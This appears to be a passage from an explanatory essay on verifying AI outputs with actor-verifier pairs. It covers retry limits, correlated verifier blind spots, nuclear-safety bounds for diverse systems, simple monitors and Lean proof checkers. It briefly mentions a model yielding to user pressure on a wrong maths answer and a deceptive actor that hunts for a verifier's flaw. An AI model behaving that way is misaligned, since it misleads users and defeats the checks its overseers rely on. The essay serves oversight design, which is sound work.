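The gain can't all be due to the verifier. Gemini nearly always used up its reasoning allowance on the first draft, and each later step gave it a new one. The researchers also ran the whole procedure several times when necessary. They didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but they report from experience that it seldom missed a critical error and that running it again would very likely catch one it had missed.

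Proofs suit this method unusually well because they set out the reasoning for the verifier to inspect, and an objection to one step gives the solver something specific to repair. Rejecting a correct proof also does little harm, because the solver can clarify it and resubmit. If a verifier accepted 90% of correct proofs and made its mistakes independently, only 59% of correct proofs would pass five checks in a row. That would be a serious loss if the solver had only one attempt, but it is tolerable when the solver can keep trying.

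### Where these systems stand in late 2026

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved a perfect score of 42 in July 2026. The best scores from Google DeepMind and OpenAI a year earlier were 35.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, describe a system that solved all six 2026 Olympiad problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, and again with Kimi-K3, a model anyone can download. One agent writes a solution, and a separate reviewer examines a frozen copy without seeing the writer's reasoning. The proof must also pass a checker for Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem rather than an easier one.

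Barring a bug, such a checker never accepts a wrong proof of the stated theorem, so retrying is safe. On a set of 304 harder tasks, many at research level, the system solved 251, compared with 112 for GPT-5.6 without it. Retrying produced no false successes on the other 53. But the theorem must also match the original problem. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that adds a final judge to compare the formal proof with the problem and the informal solution, and reports an incomplete proof if they don't match. That judge can make mistakes, so with enough retries it may accept a proof that doesn't match.

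A system that worked only in ordinary language shows what can go wrong without a formal checker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which entered the 2026 olympiad using three versions of the Nemotron model. It wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round and could revise them in up to seven more rounds, with 192 attempts in each. It accepted a proof only if two of the versions gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgments.

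This strictness was reasonable because the rounds allow up to 1,728 attempts at one problem. If all 1,728 proofs were wrong and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, at least one would pass 82% of the time.

Official graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal, while its own verifiers put the total at about 32. The difference came from two problems that the graders had given one point each. A separate jury of models later marked the proofs and made the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models had a "shared blind spot", which more judgments of the same kind would probably not have removed.

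Retrying is also limited by what the actor can produce. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares a program that runs a model in a loop with the coding agents provided by the models' makers. The program raised GLM 5.2's olympiad score from 20.7 to 32.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.0 points. However, none of the 18 runs using models below the strongest solved the third problem, with or without the loop. The program and the makers' agents also differed in their tools and running time, so looping may not explain the whole gain.

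### Adding independent verifiers

A builder can make each output pass more verifiers instead of giving the actor more attempts. If the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the running example, a second verifier of the same quality raises the odds of correctness from 21:1 to 189:1, and a third raises them to 1,701:1. The accuracy of released outputs rises from 95% to 99.5% and then to 99.94%, while the number of correct outputs released per 100 cases falls from 63 to 57 and then to 51.

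Aksu shows that under this assumption, the number of verifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the target reliability. Here, each additional verifier multiplies reliability by nine, no matter how reliable the pair already is, so stacking checks looks very attractive in theory.

### Why later verifiers catch less

Han works out what happens when the verifiers tend to miss the same errors. Some wrong outputs are more convincing than others, so let α be the chance that a verifier accepts a particular wrong output. To keep the formula simple, suppose for now that the verifiers accept every correct output.

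A wrong output with a given α passes k verifiers with probability αᵏ. Averaging over all the actor's wrong outputs gives the share that pass all k, which Han calls mₖ. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after k verifiers = p ÷ (1 − p) ÷ mₖ, where mₖ = average of αᵏ

If every wrong output has the same α, mₖ is αᵏ, and each verifier multiplies the odds by the same amount. Otherwise, the errors that reach a later verifier are a biased sample, because they are the ones the earlier verifiers failed to catch.

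Suppose an actor produces 100 wrong outputs. Ninety are clumsy, each with a 5% chance of passing a verifier, and ten are convincing, each with a 55% chance. The first verifier accepts 10 of the 100 on average, and more than half of those are convincing. The second accepts 33% of the errors that reach it, and the third accepts 52%. The later verifiers are as good as the first, but they accept a larger share of errors because most of the clumsy ones have already been rejected.

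The next verifier's false-accept rate is mₖ₊₁ ÷ mₖ, and Han proves that this rate always rises with k unless all wrong outputs are equally convincing. Each verifier therefore catches a smaller share of the wrong outputs that reach it than the one before it did.

Han compares the two cases for an actor that is right half the time and verifiers that accept 30% of its wrong outputs on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output is 0.3. These numbers come from the formulas, not from tests of real models.

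| Verifiers | Released accuracy if independent | Released accuracy if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With ten verifiers, assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000. Going from five verifiers to ten would divide the failure rate by about 400 if they were independent, but with the correlation it divides the rate by less than three.

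### The blind-spot ceiling

Released accuracy keeps rising in Han's table because no error is certain to pass. Now suppose that a share B of the actor's errors falls in a blind spot that all the verifiers have, so that α is 1 for those errors. However many verifiers the builder adds, mₖ can't fall below B:

highest possible odds = p ÷ (1 − p) ÷ B

When a fifth of the errors are in the blind spot, the odds for the 70% actor can't exceed about 11.7 to 1, or 92% accuracy. Reaching 95% would require a blind spot that covers at most about 12% of the errors, and reaching 99% would require one that covers at most 2.4%.

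The running example can't reach even 92%, because its verifiers also reject a tenth of correct outputs. The table assumes that the verifiers make these false rejections independently and, outside the blind spot, miss errors independently.

| Verifiers | Correct released per 100 | Wrong released per 100 | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 8.4 | 88% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 6.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 51.0 | 6.0 | 89% |
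| 10 | 24.4 | 6.0 | 80% |

The third verifier makes the accepted outputs less reliable. Nearly all the errors that reach it are in the blind spot, so it accepts 97% of them but only 90% of the correct outputs. Its likelihood ratio is about 3.2 when used alone but below 1 in third place. Han shows that this eventually happens in any such stack if each verifier rejects a fixed share of correct outputs.

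False rejections may overlap too. Verifiers often reject the same correct but unusual answers, so once the first verifier has removed those, later ones reject fewer correct answers. Han gives an example where the chance of acceptance varies among correct outputs and among wrong ones. The accuracy of released outputs peaks at 79% with five verifiers and falls to 62% with 20, while the formula that assumes independence predicts almost 100%.

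A different kind of verifier can catch errors that more copies of the first would miss. Suppose the second verifier in the running example accepts the usual 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, but its mistakes are independent of the first one's blind spot. The pair then passes 56.7 correct outputs and 0.84 wrong ones, so released accuracy is 98.5%. Han also recommends changing the model family, the type of evidence or the method instead of adding similar checks.

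To find out whether another copy of the verifier would help, a builder can run the verifier twice on a sample of the actor's known errors. In the running example with the blind spot, the verifier accepts 28% of them the first time. If the two verdicts were independent, it would accept 8% both times, but it accepts 21%, so most errors that pass once will pass again.

Finding the ceiling itself takes much more data. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. The first had a ceiling of 91%, and the second had no ceiling below 100%. Their records looked almost the same with five verdicts per error but were clearly different with 50.

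### What real panels of models add

Some tests on real models fit the independent formula well at first. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had a model generate responses until at least four of six checkers approved one. In one task, a user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem. Without checkers, the model gave in 62% of the time. With them, 15.6% of approved responses were wrong, almost exactly as the formula predicted. In the other task, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret. The checkers reduced failures from 22% to 3.2%, but a formula with constant acceptance rates had predicted 2.2%, and one that let acceptance rates vary between responses predicted 4.2%.

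Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can keep falling exponentially as spending rises if the checkers approve some good response more often than any bad one. From this they estimate that failures could fall to one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the usual cost. Their samples are too small to support that estimate. The password estimate used 11 bad responses, which could have missed a type that made up a fifth of all failures. If the checkers always approved that type, spending more would not eliminate those failures.

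Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a larger panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

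effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

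Kohli studied majority votes, so the figure of two votes doesn't directly apply to verifiers that must all accept. The closest comparison is the 319 cases in which all nine judges agreed. They were right in 91% of these, while independent judges would have been right almost every time. Some of that gap may not be due to model error, because the sample deliberately included many questions on which the human annotators disagreed.

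The value of extra judges also depends on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared a single judgment with the majority vote of nine judgments drawn at random from eight models. On difficult science questions, using nine judgments raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points, with the largest gain when the actor had 64 attempts. On maths problems, it added almost nothing, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models.

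### When to stop

A shared blind spot also makes retrying more dangerous. Suppose the actor can't solve a problem and a fifth of its wrong answers fall in the blind spot. With one verifier, a wrong answer is almost certain to pass within 20 fresh attempts. With two verifiers that share the blind spot, the chance that one passes is still 99%. A builder therefore has to limit attempts even when the combined verifiers look strict.

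Aksu's version of the gate has such a limit. It returns the first accepted answer and abstains after T rejections. In simulated programming tests, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stopping at the first acceptance succeeded about as often as using the whole budget and took 5% to 25% less computation.

To set the retry limit, a builder can label a sample of released outputs and group them by the attempt on which the verifier accepted them. The limit can then be the last attempt whose accepted answers still meet the standard for release. In the example with 70 solvable problems and 30 impossible ones, 95% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 70% on the second and 21% on the third. Overall accuracy across released outputs is a poor guide because the high accuracy of first attempts hides the decline on later ones.

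If there are too few labelled cases for this, the builder can plan for the worst case, where the actor can't solve the problem and every attempt is wrong. With a false-accept rate of f, the chance of releasing a wrong answer within T fresh attempts is then 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, or roughly T × f when T × f is small. To keep that chance below 5%, the builder can allow five attempts if the verifier's false-accept rate is 1%, but not even a single attempt if it is 10%. With a formal proof checker, the budget can limit the number of attempts instead.

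The count has to include every attempt at the same case, because each one gives the verifier another chance to be wrong. This includes attempts made in a new conversation, with a reworded request or by another actor, as well as asking the same verifier again about an unchanged answer.

If every allowed attempt is rejected, the pair should report that it has no answer. Moshkov and colleagues' system submitted its highest-ranked proof even if none had passed, which is sensible in a contest that doesn't penalize wrong proofs. A payment system that did the same would send whichever rejected payment looked least suspicious.

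## Deciding how much confidence the pair has earned

The most direct way to measure a pair's accuracy is to run it, label a random sample of what it releases and count the errors. This test picks up shared errors and leaks past the gate, including those the builder hasn't thought of. It also needs few labels if the standard is modest. By the earlier rule for clean records, 59 released outputs without an error support a claim of 95% released accuracy, and about 300 support 99%. But a pair has to be well above the standard to be likely to pass. The pair in the running example, which is right about 95.5% of the time, would get through 59 outputs without an error only 6% of the time. A builder with a pair this close to the standard needs a larger sample and a test that allows some errors.

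The required sample grows as the tolerable error rate shrinks. To show that a pair makes at most one error in a million, a builder needs about 3 million labelled outputs with no errors among them. If an expert takes a minute to label each one, that is 25 years of full-time work.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant and the test resembles real use, then:

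chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Raising it to 99% takes 99,000 clean hours.

Regulators want critical systems on civil aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

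Some systems can be tested faster than they run in real life. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it handles ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is 16 months. Many actor-verifier pairs are closer to the second case. But as Butler and Finelli point out, the tester also has to check whether each answer is right, and this often takes longer than producing it.

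Fixing the errors that testing reveals brings diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure rose nearly fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the common faults first, and the rest are rare and hard to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair counts for less. The same is true when a builder updates the actor or the verifier.

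Aircraft still get approved because regulators don't rely on testing alone. Suppose careful design and analysis have made an assessor 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that n hours without a failure then make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand hours of testing can therefore support 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and a first year without failures can support the second. This works only if the assessor has a good reason to think the system may be free of dangerous faults. Nobody has such a reason for a language model, but someone might for a very simple device.

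### Sizewell B and the bound

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either can bring the reactor to a safe state on its own, so a dangerous failure happens only if both fail on the same demand, which is what engineers call an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down.

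Nobody could credibly claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of software were free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system was simple enough that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine these two kinds of claim for a complex system, A, and a simple one, B. B is perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs, though it may have other defects. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect.

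1. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on most of the demands that defeat A. To be cautious, assume that it works on none of them. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. That chance equals the chance that B is imperfect multiplied by the chance that A fails, given that B is imperfect.
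4. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand comes up. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A will fail on this demand.

It follows that:

chance that the pair fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. (Like Littlewood and Rushby, this leaves out worn or broken hardware, which engineers understand better than design faults.)

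### Why this product is legitimate

Multiplying two failure rates would be a mistake because the demands A fails on may also be hard for B, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. If B failed on 1 demand in 100, those failures could include all of A's, and the pair would then fail on 1 demand in 1,000. That is 100 times the bound above, although the two input figures are numerically the same.

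Imperfection is different because it is a property of B as a whole, not of a particular demand. The second step of the proof also assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so no correlation between their failures can make the result worse.

The bound of 1 in 100,000 is an average, so it can mislead a builder who uses many copies of one verifier. If 100 teams working in the same way each designed a version of B, on average 99 versions would be perfect and one would be flawed. A pair with the flawed version may fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and the other pairs never fail. If a company runs one design 100 million times, the expected number of failures is at most 1,000, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of as many as 100,000.

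In an actor-verifier pair, the actor corresponds to A, and the joint failure is the release of a wrong output. Suppose the verifier in the running example were a simple device that accepts 90% of correct outputs and has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any flaw that lets a wrong output through. The pair would release 63 correct outputs per 100 cases and, on average, at most 0.3 wrong ones. A released output would have at least a 99.5% chance of being correct, compared with 95% for the original verifier.

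A builder can't get this result with a language model as the verifier. Every such verifier described so far accepts some wrong outputs, so pB is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the pair releases wrong outputs no more often than the actor produces them.

A possibly perfect verifier is also useful against a deceptive actor. Such an actor may search for the verifier's flaw, so pA is no longer a steady rate and the fourth step fails. The first two steps still hold, and they limit the chance of a wrong release to pB, whatever the actor does. The assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does is realistic for an actor searching for flaws, though it seems extreme for a reactor.

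### What the product leaves out

The proof treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and the doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor. If they did, A fails on 1 demand in 100 and B has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, both chances are negligible. The averages are again 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the pair's failure probability could be 1 in 10,000, ten times the product of the averages.

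Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault that defeats both systems:

chance that the pair fails ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the total in their example to 2 in 100,000. As the two systems improve, C soon becomes the largest term. Improving both to 1 in 10,000 would cut the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports the same limit: the rate of common failures, rather than random ones, capped the reliability that assessors could claim.

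A faulty specification can make separate components fail together. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one judged healthier controlled the pumps. On this flight, that computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. The choice of computer and the suppressed warning both resulted from a mistaken idea of what counted as healthy. Proving that each part met its specification would not have revealed that mistake.

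The product also leaves out needless shutdowns. Either system can shut the reactor down alone, so adding B adds B's false alarms. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, suggest that a reactor might face about two demands a year. At that rate, a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 misses a shutdown once in 500 years. If B eliminates nearly all of those misses but causes one needless shutdown every ten years, it prevents one missed shutdown for every 50 needless ones. That is a good trade for a reactor but may be a bad one where stopping is dangerous.

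### A simple monitor for a complex system

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a design that is closer to an actor and a verifier. A complex system does all the work, and a simple monitor raises an alarm when it sees something unsafe. Other systems then ignore the complex system's output. Since the complex system runs continuously, the bound uses rates per hour:

rate of missed failures ≤ M + (failure rate of the complex system × chance that the monitor is imperfect)

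M is the rate of failures caused by anything the actor and the monitor share, such as a sensor. If M is small, a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect cuts the rate of dangerous failures almost a thousandfold.

The monitor can be simple because it checks only for conditions that must never occur, which is usually much easier than working out what to do. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking these conditions from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the detailed requirements of its components. On the A340, a monitor that checked whether fuel was spread sensibly among the tanks would have raised the alarm early, with little risk of false alarms.

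A monitor can work exactly as specified and still do harm if it checks the wrong thing. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as proof of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Checking the monitor against its specification would not have helped, because the specification itself was wrong.

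Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same design to AI. An AI system could fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that it stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it doesn't. The safety of people outside the area then doesn't depend on the AI. A self-driving car is harder to monitor because the monitor needs the positions of other road users, and finding them usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle more than five seconds before hitting her, but it kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect check of the car's planned route would have been useless if it relied on the same classifications and predictions.

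One remedy is to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. Another is to use several layers, as nuclear plants do. A capable but fallible verifier can catch most problems early, and a crude, simple one can stop anything disastrous. We then don't have to claim that the capable verifier is perfect, because its job is to keep the crude one from having to intervene often.

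### What later papers changed

The hardest part of Littlewood and Rushby's method is choosing C. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) gives a way to avoid this, which Littlewood and Rushby describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. This holds regardless of how the two doubts are related, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts, which is 15%.

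The other 15% is still a problem, because the rule doesn't limit how bad the pair might be in that case. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that B's chance of being seriously flawed is below 1 in 100. The pair's average failure probability could still be about 5%, because both systems might be hopeless in the same 5% of possibilities. If the assessor is also certain that these figures are no worse than 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the limit drops to about 5 in a million. In this example, the modest guarantee about the worst case lowers the limit far more than the stronger but uncertain claims do.

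Zhao and colleagues also replace perfection with something easier to support by testing. A long clean record can't distinguish a perfect system from a nearly perfect one. In the worst case, no number of clean tests raises confidence in perfection at all. They therefore call a system quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some tiny number ε. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. With pB now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

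chance that the pair fails ≤ pA × pB + ε × (1 − pB)

Clean tests now increase confidence in B. One illustration assumes at least a 90% chance, before testing, that B is perfect. The upper limit on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect is then 10% after one clean test, 4.7% after 1,000 and 2.5% after 100,000.

These results apply only if B might be perfect or close to it. In most actor-verifier pairs, both parts are plainly fallible. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) studied that case in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, after talking to engineers who were licensing a real protection system. The engineers had claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for its two halves and multiplied them to get 1 in a million. They argued that both claims were so cautious that the result would be safe even if the failures were somewhat correlated. Littlewood and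 Povyakalo objected that nobody had checked whether the caution outweighed the correlation.

In their alternative, the assessor also estimates the chance that the two halves fail together more often than independent systems would. The higher that chance, the more the whole pair has to be tested. If one half fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 1,000, an assessor who puts the chance at 10% needs 43,667 demands without a failure to support a claim of 1 failure in a million demands. An assessor who puts it at 1% needs 1,055. Both are far fewer than the 3 million or so needed with testing alone. But the assessor's estimate changes the amount of testing about fortyfold, and there is no practical way to check whether it is right.

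### An untrusted prover and a small proof checker

Mathematics offers one of the best candidates for a perfect verifier. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, whereas the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, the proof-checking language described earlier.

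Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, and the prover looks for a proof by any method. A small core program called the kernel then checks the proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel is sound, it doesn't matter whether the prover has failed thousands of times or is trying to cheat. The chance that a false theorem gets through is at most the chance that the kernel, or the computer running it, has a flaw that lets one through.

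Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain errors, and that even a correct proof may be about a formal description that doesn't match reality. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the first problem, as proof checkers have since done, but not the second. The second problem is smaller in pure mathematics than in engineering, because the formal statement only has to match what mathematicians mean, not how an aircraft behaves.

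A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that for every whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If someone wrote "for some n" by mistake, Lean's kernel would accept a proof for n = 4 alone, which Fermat found in the seventeenth century. The prover might also add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, so a reader has to check the list of assumptions, which Lean can print. Checking the definitions and assumptions takes expertise, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

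Two formal statements help with some of these doubts. If two people wrote the definitions separately, someone could use Lean to prove that the statements are equivalent. A mistake would then go unnoticed only if it were in both. This does little to rule out a flaw in the kernel, however. Running the proof through a second checker, written by other people, would be a better test of that.

### What must still be trusted

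A builder who trusts neither the actor nor the verifier still has to trust the measured acceptance rates. Those rates depend on accurate labels and on a sample that resembles the real work. A second person can check the labels by redoing a few of them. The rates no longer apply once the actor or the verifier changes.

The builder also has to trust the gate, which must block every rejected output and release exactly what the verifier approved. The gate is the best candidate for possible perfection, even if both the actor and the verifier are language models, because it only has to look up the verdict and compare the output with the approved version, without interpreting the output. The builder can keep it short, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct.

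The case for independence is the hardest to check. The builder doesn't need to make it for a single verifier whose false-accept rate was measured on the actor's own errors, but does need it to multiply the rates of several verifiers or to claim a failure rate too low to measure. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 cases, confirming that they fail together only once in 100 million would take hundreds of millions of cases, which is as much work as testing the pair directly.

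Doubts about the measurements, the gate and the case for independence can add up. If a builder is 95% confident in the first, 98% in the second and 85% in the third, confidence in a figure that depends on all three could be as low as 78%. A claim of "one error in 10,000" would then have up to a 22% chance of resting on a false premise.

So some trust is always needed, but moving it can reduce how much. With a proof checker, trust moves from a huge model that nobody fully understands to a small program, the kernel, that many people can inspect and that checks every later proof. The kernel also has no motives and doesn't change when a company releases a new prover. With two language models, trust moves to a set of labels and an argument that the models fail on different cases. The labels are easier to check than the models, but the argument may not be, and the builder has to renew both after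 every update.
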